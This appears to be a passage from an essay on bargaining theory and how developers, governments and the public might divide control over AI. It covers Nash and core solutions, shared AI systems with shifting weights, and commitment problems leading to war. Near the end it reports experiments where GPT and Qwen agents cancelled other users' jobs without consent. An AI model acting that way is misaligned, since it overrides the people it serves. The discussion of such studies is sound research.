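To prove this, we can choose scales on which each outside option is worth 0 and the agreement with the largest product is worth 1 to each party. No available agreement can then be worth more than 2 in total. If one were, a lottery that gave it a small chance, and otherwise gave each party 1, would have a larger product. A longer list containing every agreement worth up to 2 in total would be symmetric between the parties, so they would choose 1 each from it. By the independence condition, they would choose the same agreement from the actual list.

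In the example, if the developer gets *x*, the product is (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 65. The developer then gets 65 and the government 35, which is each party's outside option plus half of the 50-unit surplus. If their outside options were equal, they would get 50 each. The party with the better outside option gets a larger share, whether or not that advantage deserves a reward.

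This gives each party a reason to improve its outside option even if it never intends to use that option. If the developer raised its own from 40 to 50, its share would rise from 65 to 70. Cutting the government's from 10 to 0 would have the same effect. The developer would give up almost 5 units for either change, although neither increases the total. If both parties each gave up 5 units to raise their outside options by 10, the split would stay the same and each would be 5 units worse off. Nash set this problem aside by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent. That assumption fails when a state builds its own AI to improve its bargaining position.

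Nash also assumed that the parties were equally skilled at bargaining. Later versions of his rule, which *Rational Bargaining* (2026) builds on, instead give each party a weight for its bargaining power. If the developer had 80 percent of the weight, it would take 80 percent of the surplus and end up with 80 units, while the government would end up with 20.

The division also depends on the shape of each party's utility. Suppose again that there are 99 units to divide and both outside options are zero. If one party has the levelling-off utility *x*/(*x* + 1) and the other values every unit equally, the Nash solution gives the first party 9 units and the second 90. The first party is easily satisfied, so it has little reason to seize everything, but this also makes it a weak bargainer.

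Parties can also trade across issues. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, and each values what he gets more than what he gives up. Similarly, if a government cares most about military uses of AI and a developer cares most about its products, the government could have the final say over military uses and the developer over its products.

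### Why reasonable rules disagree

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with the requirement that a party should not lose when the available agreements improve in its favour. The resulting four conditions lead to a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose A and B have outside options of zero. A could gain at most 100 units of computing capacity, and B, perhaps a small country, at most 20 because it has no use for more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each five sixths of its maximum. The table compares this with the Nash solution and two other common rules.

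| Rule | Aim | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 80 | 20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the maximum gain | 83 | 17 |
| Egalitarian | Largest gain for whoever gains least, without waste | 80 | 20 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total gain | 80 to 100 | 0 to 20 |

The disagreement grows if B can use up to 50 units. The Nash solution then gives each party 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33. If B can use all 100, both rules give each party 50. Raising B's limit from 50 to 100 does not change the Nash solution, because the parties would not choose to give B more than 50 anyway, but it changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which depends on the most that B could hope for.

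Their condition is attractive when technology keeps changing which agreements are possible. Suppose that A and B rate agreements from 0 to 100, that either could have 100 if the other got nothing, and that the best compromise is worth 75 to each. A new technology then allows an agreement worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Whatever A gets, B could now do at least as well as before. But the Nash solution moves to the new agreement, so B loses 5 points and has a reason to obstruct the technology. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties about 77.

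Neither rule is obviously unreasonable, so each party can defend the one that favours it on principle.

### When two parties can exclude a third

When there are three or more parties, some of them may also reject a division by making a separate deal. The core is the set of divisions that no party or group of parties could improve on by breaking away. This set can be empty. *The Core* (Narahari, 2012), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of three people who divide a sum by majority vote.

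Suppose three equally powerful parties have 100 units to divide, and any two can seize everything. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50 and keep 50, and so on without end.

Now let *v* be the amount that any two parties could secure without the third. To keep every pair from leaving, the division must give each pair at least *v*. Adding up the three pairs counts every party twice, so

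3*v* ≤ 2 × 100.

A stable division therefore exists only if *v* is no more than about 67. At that limit, only the equal split is stable. If any two parties could secure all 100 units, satisfying every pair would take 150.

These three parties have a balance of power, since none can impose its will on the other two. Even with equal power, two of them could still exclude the third unless any pair that breaks away loses at least a third of the total.

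When some pairs are stronger than others, an equal split can be unstable even though other splits are stable. In one of Narahari's examples, scaled to 100 units, A and B could secure 25 together, A and C 50, and B and C 75. An equal split would give B and C only about 67 together, so they would leave. If A got 20, B 35 and C 45, no party or pair would gain by leaving.

The parties may still settle when the core is empty. Narahari, following the economist Roger Myerson, points out that binding contracts may prevent them from leaving an agreement, or they may fear that further deals would make them worse off. In an experiment reported in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014), three-way agreements were the most likely result even when the core was empty.

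Other experiments are less encouraging for the third party. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked groups of three students to divide a prize by majority vote. When the game allowed only one proposal, 86 percent of proposals at the California Institute of Technology gave a meaningful share to just one other player, and the proposer kept an average of 77 percent in those proposals. In games with up to three rounds, the students found it harder to tell who was in a weak position, and offers became more equal, but mostly between the proposer and one partner. About three quarters of the proposals still left the third player with almost nothing.

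Equal votes also do not remove the advantage of proposing first. In an example from Agranov and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol each get one chance, in that order, to propose how to divide 100, and two votes pass a proposal. If all three proposals fail, they get 20, 30 and 50. In the last round, Carol would offer Alice 20 for her vote and leave Bob with nothing. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would offer Alice the same 20 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's opening proposal fails, and Alice can take all 100 with Carol's vote. The students rarely reasoned this far ahead, but a developer or government that drafts the first version of a rule may have a similar advantage.

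### Can developers and governments leave out the public?

Suppose developers, a government and the public would produce 100 units by cooperating, and the developers and the government could secure 90 without the public. No stable division can give the public more than 10. If it got 15, the other two would be left with 85 and would do better on their own. The public's share cannot exceed what its participation adds to the total, regardless of how many people the public includes.

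If strikes, boycotts, lost elections and blocked data centers reduced what the government and the developers could secure together to 60, the public could hold up to 40. An equal split would then be stable, as long as no other pair could secure more than 67. A government stake in AI companies could instead increase what the government and the developers could secure together, unless the law directed the proceeds to the public.

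Competition within the public also weakens it. Narahari describes a market in which two people each own a left glove, three people each own a right glove, and only pairs have value. The owners of the left gloves get all the value, because one right-glove owner will be without a partner and could undercut any other who asked for a share. Towns that compete to host data centers may be in the same position, since a developer can turn to another town if one demands too much. They do better if they agree to hold out together.

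The same result holds with a million left gloves and a million and one right gloves, which makes the core look too sensitive to small differences. Narahari shows that if the traders ignore gains smaller than about a millionth of a pair's value, almost any division between the two sides becomes stable. Changing partners costs real towns and developers much more than that, so a small surplus of willing towns would not necessarily leave the towns with nothing.

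### Vetoes and deadlock

A public veto would give the developers and the government the most to lose from excluding the public, since they could secure nothing without its consent. But it would not protect other parties that lack a veto. *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, covers games in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing. The core of such a game is empty if nobody has a veto, and if some parties have one, every stable division gives nothing to the rest.

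*Links Are Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of countries that bargain over a network of agreements. As the countries become more patient, those whose participation is indispensable divide the whole surplus equally, and the others get nothing. If only developers and governments have vetoes over AI, an arrangement that leaves out the public could therefore be stable.

If all three parties have a veto, even a split of 98, 1 and 1 is in the core, as long as no party could do better alone. The parties must still bargain over the division, and any of them can hold up agreement. If each veto holder independently blocked one proposal in ten, 73 percent of proposals would pass with three holders, 35 percent with ten, and 12 percent with twenty.

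Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on what happens when the parties cannot agree. A system stays off the market if developers need unanimous consent to release it, but everyone remains free to race if governments need unanimous consent to adopt a safety rule.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how voting rules affect AI agents. Copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, represented three groups, each with instructions to get the best payoff for its group. One agent made the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff. The agents played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two conditions, which produced 24 final offers for each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both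 benefited all three groups. The vetoes therefore prevented harm, but the other 22 negotiations ended without a deal, even though every game included a plan that would have helped all three groups.

A second experiment with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows how this can happen. In one game, the three groups had fallbacks of 41, 42 and 42. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 to them. The first agent, which controlled the offer, instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second agent vetoed it. In all 60 games, the agent at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended in agreement on such a plan. When the proposer saw a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31.

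The vetoes worked well. The agents approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the threatened agent rejected all 83 that would have hurt its group. Much of the deadlock came from the proposer's control over what reached a vote. Even with the counts, the proposer did only about as well as if it had chosen a plan at random. An arrangement with many vetoes might therefore work better if any party could force a vote on its own proposal. Ali did not test this, and the games were simple, with known payoffs and a single final offer.

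### AI agents that disagree about fairness

Parties can also fail to agree because they have different ideas of a fair deal, even if none of them wants to exploit the others. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with two games. In one, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky concerts and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

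| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is the Nash solution. Each choice can be defended on a reasonable principle, but if A insists on Bach and B on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

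In the other game, two agents collect coins on a grid. They must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it rewards one of them more than the other. Each agent can also collect a disagreement coin of its own colour by itself. The agents maximise their total reward by always taking cooperation coins. A principle that penalises inequality would sometimes let the less fortunate agent take a disagreement coin.

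Stastny and colleagues trained the agents by trial and error, using two methods. In the first, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to pursue the best outcome according to a given principle and to punish a partner that departs from it. The second, LOLA, specifies no principle, but each agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Agents from separate training runs then played together, as they might if two companies had each trained a negotiator. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In the games above, the agents did much worse when they followed different principles.

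The table shows the scores of the tit-for-tat agents in the coin game. A score of 1 means the best possible outcome by at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed. Flexible agents could switch between the principles.

| | Player 2 maximises the total | Player 2 penalises inequality | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
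| **Player 1 penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score fell to 0.12 when player 1 maximised the total and player 2 penalised inequality. It was 0.92 when they swapped principles, so different principles do not always lead to a low score. This is probably because each agent demanded more than the other would grant in the first pairing, but less in the second. Stastny and colleagues also found that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

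Flexibility helped a great deal. In the bad pairing, the score rose to 0.91 if player 1 was flexible and to 0.69 if player 2 was. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever principle a stubborn partner insists on. Each principal therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, which can lead back to the pairing that scored 0.12. (A joint system could avoid this clash, if the principals could agree on what it should do.)

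*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a similar danger, the commitment race. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. AI systems or their owners might likewise rush to commit themselves to their demands. Clifton points out that transparency could help or hurt. Close monitoring might catch a dangerous commitment early, but it could also encourage such commitments, because they only put pressure on the other side if that side can see them.

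The agents in these experiments were small and could not discuss their differences, but language models can. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two language-model agents debated how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One followed an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, while the other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. After three rounds, their joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own allocation met, though the biased agents were only partly persuaded. The agents had no stake in the outcome, so rival companies or states might find it harder to negotiate a deal.

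When language models bargain over prices or goods, they often agree too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) finds that they accept most offers, while people make strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks, reports that they reached agreements easily, but that these were rarely both efficient and fair. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) finds that the final deal depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. Agents like these might quickly settle on a division of influence that their principals would later reject.

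None of these tests pairs language models that hold opposing principles in a game where both lose if they fail to agree. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety scenarios based on classic games, includes a version of the concert problem. But in 90 percent of its scenarios, the same outcome gives the largest total payoff, the largest product of payoffs and the best result for the worse-off player, which leaves little room for disagreement about fairness. Even so, models scored 6 points lower on average when they played with a different model instead of a copy of themselves, and most of that drop was in the scores of the most cooperative models.

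## Can one AI system serve several parties who disagree?

Parties whose separate AI agents might clash over what is fair could instead build one system together. Two states might share a military AI, for example, or several companies might share a security system. They would have to agree beforehand how much the system should favour each of them when their wishes conflict.

### Harsanyi's theorem

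The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows the options. It concerns policies, meaning complete plans for what a system will do in response to whatever it observes. If the principals agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, every Pareto optimal policy maximises

(A's weight × A's expected utility) + (B's weight × B's expected utility),

where the weights add up to 1 and never change.

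*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a geometric proof. Each policy is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The system can choose between two policies by lottery, so every point on the straight line between them is also available, and the points form a shape without dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

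The weights determine how much influence each party has, and the theorem does not specify them. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. A system that gives A all the weight and B none is also Pareto optimal, although Critch points out that two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it. The parties therefore still have to bargain, but over two numbers instead of everything the system might do.

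A party's weight can differ from its share of the benefits. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and the robot can either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. The robot cuts the cake if their weights are equal, and still does if Alice's weight rises to 0.6, but it gives her the whole cake once her weight passes two thirds.

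### When the parties' beliefs differ

Harsanyi's formula no longer covers every Pareto optimal policy if the parties disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

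*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), like earlier work by Critch, shows that a Pareto optimal system must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the system has since observed. A party whose predictions come true therefore gains influence over the system's goals as well as its forecasts.

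The proof uses an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, A is right about how the world works and the system should pursue A's goals, and if it lands tails, the same is true of B. Any policy that is Pareto optimal for the two parties is the best policy for a single decision-maker who cannot see the coin and whose initial probabilities for heads and tails are the two weights. This decision-maker updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The proof doesn't require anyone to believe that the coin is real or that good forecasters have better values.

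Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a 90 percent probability while B gives it 10 percent. If the event happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose A and B give the same probabilities to a second, independent event. If it also happens, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. If it doesn't, they return to 0.5 each.

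The table shows what this would mean if the system then had to divide 99 units of resources. Like the earlier examples of guaranteed shares, it uses linear utility and the utility *x*/(*x* + 1), which levels off.

| Events in a row that A predicted | A's weight | B's weight | B's units if utility levels off | B's units if utility is linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | Any number |
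| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |

Parties whose utility levels off lose influence more gradually, because the first few units matter so much to them that they still get some even with a small weight. With linear utility, B loses everything after one wrong prediction.

Milder disagreements can have the same effect over a longer period. Suppose A gives each of 100 independent events a 60 percent chance and B gives each a 40 percent chance. If 60 of them happen, A's weight ends up about 3,300 times as large as B's. An AI system that makes thousands of observations a day could reach that point quickly.

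B can limit the damage by being less dogmatic. If B assigns at least a 10 percent chance to A's whole view of the world being correct, B's probability for any series of events is at least a tenth of A's. B's weight then cannot fall below about 9 percent, however well A predicts.

### From balance to control

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation where an agent moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice makes one move in five go wrong.

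In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised party 1's weight relative to party 2's, and after eight moves the ratio had grown about sixfold. The agent then turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the same agent's first move went wrong. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and the agent headed for goal 2.

The researchers also estimated how well the losing party would expect to do at each step, by simulating 100 continuations according to that party's own beliefs. Party 2 kept expecting the agent to slip, which would have decided the matter in its favour, so it stayed confident until the agent turned. Its expectations then fell sharply. A losing party may therefore get little warning, even if it can see exactly how the system works.

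An arrangement that both parties prefer at the start can thus leave one of them in almost complete control. The loser then has a reason to break the deal, as Desai and colleagues recognise. Suppose Bob could leave and get a smaller cake of his own, worth 10 to him. Before anyone sees the shared cake, he expects 27 from the deal, so he stays. Once he sees that the cake is red, he would get nothing from the deal and would do better to leave.

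In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) suggest that contracts could attract more support if they settled such bets openly, provided that the parties would still honour them afterwards. The mathematics does not cover this condition, because in it the parties choose a policy once and take no further action. Real states and companies might be able to interfere with the system later or build another.

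### Should parties bet their influence?

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he wants people with different beliefs to be able to share control of AI because sharing a powerful technology is fairer and means people don't have to fight over it. He values Pareto optimality mainly because it makes agreement more likely. If a plan omits an improvement that would leave nobody worse off, one party might expect to do better without an agreement and needlessly reject the plan. Critch and Russell worry that two nations that fail to agree on a joint system might race to build separate ones, leaving both less time to make them safe.

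However, Critch does not recommend the rule. He thinks it promotes cooperation but makes it less fair, because people join partly due to false beliefs and are later worse off for having held them. He fears that someone might simply apply the formula, and that people might sign up to a system that looks excellent to all of them but turns out terribly for some.

In the cake example, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 units of utility whatever the colour, while cutting the cake would give them 40. They both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each will get 15 on average, less than the 20 they could have had for certain by cutting the cake.

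Critch therefore wants the parties to share information before they settle on a policy, perhaps with some extra weight for a party that knows more. Filan pointed out that the stock market already rewards people for what they know. Critch objected that it concentrates resources in the hands of whoever predicts it best, and Filan replied that people who know little about companies can still buy a fund that owns the whole market. The nearest equivalent here would be for a less informed party to adopt the other's forecasts. The two parties would then give the same probability to everything the system observed, so their weights would never change. This is safe only if the better-informed party reports its forecasts honestly.

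Misreporting is one of the problems that Critch leaves unsolved. A party does not always gain by supplying an accurate model of the world, although a referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suggested, in a review published with the 2018 paper, that it does and that the rule therefore prevents cheating. Suppose that Alice is 90 percent sure of red but claims to consider red and green equally likely, while Bob reports his beliefs honestly.

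| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The cake is red** | 0.83 | 0.17 | Gives it all to Alice |
| **The cake is green** | 0.36 | 0.64 | Cuts it in half |

Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, because she still wins if the cake is red and has protected herself in case it is green. Bob, by his own beliefs, expects only 18, so he would have done better to insist on cutting the cake.

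Another referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The same referee thought the parties might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Voters who misjudge how fast AI will develop are still affected by it, so they could also reasonably reject the principle that people should lose their say for making a bad forecast.

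Alternatively, the parties could exclude some things from the bet. If Alice and Bob's robot handled a long series of cakes, they could tell it to cut every second one in half and bet only on the others. Each would then expect an average of 23.5 per cake, less than the 27 they would expect from betting on every cake. But even someone who lost every bet would average 10, as much as Bob could get by leaving. Parties to a shared AI system might agree that certain rights, such as a veto over the use of force, would not depend on anyone's forecasts. Guaranteeing each party a minimum weight would offer less protection, since a party with linear utility can have a weight of 0.4 and still receive nothing.

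These guarantees are inefficient only when judged by the parties' own expectations, which cannot all be right. A guarantee that slightly reduces what each party hopes to win may be worthwhile if it keeps whichever party loses in the arrangement.

### One joint system or several compatible ones?

Developers could stop AI systems from fighting on behalf of their owners either by building a joint system or by making separate systems compatible. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article by Torges for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the two approaches.

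Torges worries that two systems could each do exactly what their developers want and still end up in a disastrous conflict. They may follow incompatible standards of fairness, like the agents in the concert and coin games. They may also start with different assumptions about each other, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. Systems trained together fail in these ways less often, because failing to agree lowers their rewards, but a system trained elsewhere may have learned different habits.

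Torges finds a parallel in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money with another, and neither gets anything if the second person refuses. In a 2005 study he cites, average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. People raised in different places may therefore disagree about which offers are acceptable. Some studies also find less cooperation between members of different cultures, but Torges considers this weak evidence, since people may simply distrust strangers.

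Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem. Any method for choosing between two ideas of fairness will favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over the method, and then over how to choose the method. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to agree because they know less about which arrangement would benefit them. They can see clearly that they would all lose from a conflict.

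Developers could make separate systems compatible without merging their projects or sharing all their goals, either by coordinating on how they train them or by adopting the same module for negotiations. A joint system would remove the need for AI systems to bargain with one another, as long as every developer takes part. Torges adds that it would be harder to back out of and would prevent a race among its members. He therefore considers it the better option for the world as a whole, unless serving several parties at once proves too difficult.

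#### How well current AI systems do

Current models can follow rules about whose wishes take priority, but not yet reliably. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users, under rules fixed in advance, in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94 percent of the time when the users' requests were compatible, but 87 percent when they conflicted. In a test of guarding confidential information, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests. Rival companies or states would need a system that protects confidential information much better before they trusted it with their secrets.

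Even so, one shared agent often does better than several separate ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of such agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent. Teams also did worse in the other three settings, which involved clinic appointments, group bookings and a queue of software changes.

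Much of the difficulty in the computing test came from agents doing nothing. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. These runs usually had better total results than runs of the same scenario without interference, so a reader who looks only at the total can miss that some users' agents overrode others.

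Simple shared rules helped a great deal. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every Opus 5 agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of the single agent, which had not received these instructions. This supports the idea that developers could make separate systems compatible. But the users in these tests had room for useful compromises, and none was a rival who would gain if the others failed.

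#### Why developers may prefer separate systems

Torges expects transaction costs to push developers towards separate, compatible systems rather than a joint one. These are the costs of finding partners, negotiating an agreement, and then running and enforcing it. Finding partners should be easy for both options because the leading developers already know one another, and negotiations could be difficult for both. The options differ mainly in how hard the agreement is to run and enforce. To build a joint system, developers have to combine teams and set up shared management, which becomes much harder as more of them join. If they instead build separate systems to a common standard, they can keep their own organisations, and Torges argues that they need little enforcement because anyone who departs from the standard also suffers from the resulting conflict.

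He knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem of this kind. The countries that built the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Concorde airliner worked together mainly because of the expense. The cost of training advanced AI might likewise lead some developers to work together, whether or not they worry about conflict between their systems.

A common standard may not enforce itself. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, a flexible agent gave way to a stubborn one. A developer could therefore gain by secretly making its system more stubborn after its rivals had made theirs flexible. To prevent this, the developers would have to inspect one another's systems, which would bring back some of the costs they had hoped to avoid.

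Torges thinks a joint system is most likely if there are only a few private developers and they understand how much is at stake. He expects states with competing national projects to be much more reluctant. These states would also have the most to fear from a system that is hard to leave, because if they lost influence over it, they could be stuck with decisions that ignored their interests. They therefore have good reason to demand guaranteed rights before joining.

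## Would an agreed division survive a shift in power?

Rights that a party secures before joining an arrangement protect it only if the others still honour them after becoming more powerful. In AI, power can shift quickly. A developer may pull far ahead of its rivals, the public may lose the leverage its labour provides, and a party's weight within a joint AI system can shrink as its forecasts prove wrong. Most of the theory about such shifts concerns states on the brink of war, but it applies to any parties that can hurt one another and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

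### Why rational parties fight

Fighting destroys things that the parties could have shared, so there should always be a division that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B both want 1 unit of something, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 0.1 units in the fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 0.4 from a fight, so both would be better off with any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what could stop the parties from agreeing on such a division.

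One obstacle is private information. Each party knows more than the other about its own strength, and has a reason to misrepresent it to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were, and Japan might have spoiled its plan to win by explaining it. A developer with a secret breakthrough is in a similar position, because proving its lead could help its rivals catch up.

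Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it, even if the parties know everything about each other. If A is growing stronger, B may fight now, even if it never expects A to attack, because it fears the peace that a stronger A will impose. In Fearon's example, German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. He thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

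An advantage to striking first also creates a commitment problem. If whoever attacks first in the example wins 65 percent of the time, each party expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of 1 unit can give both of them that much. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it, mostly because of commitment problems.

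Some forms of influence, such as a veto or command of a single AI system, are hard to divide. Fearon doubts that this is a major cause of conflict in its own right, since parties can take turns, draw lots or compensate each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that there is always some arrangement both sides would prefer to fighting, and that the difficulty is getting them to abide by it. For example, whoever lost the draw might fight anyway.

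### Matching benefits to power

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two states, A and B, that bargain over territory when neither knows how costly the other would find a war. In this model, war is least likely when the share of the territory that A already holds, *q*, equals A's chance of winning a war, *p*, whether or not the two states are equally strong. The probability of war depends on the gap *g* between *p* and *q*. It is *g* − *g*² for gaps of up to one half and stays at one quarter for larger gaps.

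| A's chance of winning | A's current share | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

A state whose share matches what it could expect to win has nothing to gain from fighting, however strong or weak it is. Equal power is therefore safest only when the benefits are equal too. The exact figures depend on what the states believe about each other's costs, but under much more general assumptions war is still least likely when the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power (*p* = *q*).

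Statistical studies of wars disagree about whether equal or unequal power is safer. Powell suggests this may be because the studies generally did not account for how the status quo divided the benefits.

The risk of conflict among AI stakeholders could therefore be high even with a balance of power, if one stakeholder kept nearly all the benefits. An equal division of benefits could be just as risky if one stakeholder were far stronger than the rest. However, the model has only two states, so it leaves out alliances, and it holds each state's strength fixed. If A's strength is growing, a division that matches power today will stop matching it, and B has to consider what A will demand then.

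### When the stakes grow as power shifts

Suppose there is 1 unit to divide in each period, and whoever wins a fight takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.5 now but will be 0.9 in the next period, and each side still loses 0.1 units by fighting.

If B fights now, it expects half of the 2 units minus the cost, or 0.9. If B waits, A can give it the whole first unit. In the second period A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 0.2. A can therefore credibly offer B up to 1.2 in total, so B has no reason to fight.

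Now suppose there are 10 units to divide in the second period. Fighting in the first period is worth 5.4 to B (half of 11, minus 0.1). In the second period, A could get 8.9 by fighting, so the most it can credibly leave B is 1.1. Even if A also gives B the whole unit from the first period, B gets only 2.1, so B fights. Both would do better if they agreed to take 5.5 each, but B knows that A would break that agreement as soon as it was strong enough.

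| | A's chance stays at 0.5 | A's chance rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 unit in the second period** | B expects 0.9 from fighting and A can offer 1.6 | B expects 0.9 from fighting and A can offer 1.2 |
| **10 units in the second period** | B expects 5.4 from fighting and A can offer 6.1 | B expects 5.4 from fighting and A can offer 2.1 |

The deal fails only if the stakes grow and power also shifts. If A's chance rises to 0.9, the deal fails once the second period is worth more than 1.75 units. If the second period is worth 10 units, the deal fails once A's chance rises above 0.57. The offers in the table are the highest that A could credibly make. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising party sets every demand and leaves the other with only what it could get by fighting. A's offers in the cases where its chance rises would then be 1.0 and 1.9, and B would make the same choices.

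Transformative AI could easily produce this combination, because the progress that puts one party ahead also makes the prize larger. Abundance then causes conflict, at least between parties that value every unit equally. If B had the levelling-off utility *x*/(*x* + 1) from the earlier examples, it would value 2.1 units at 0.68 and an even chance of all 11 at less than 0.5, so it would accept the 2.1 units. The risk of conflict is greatest for parties that always want more, such as states that care about relative strength.

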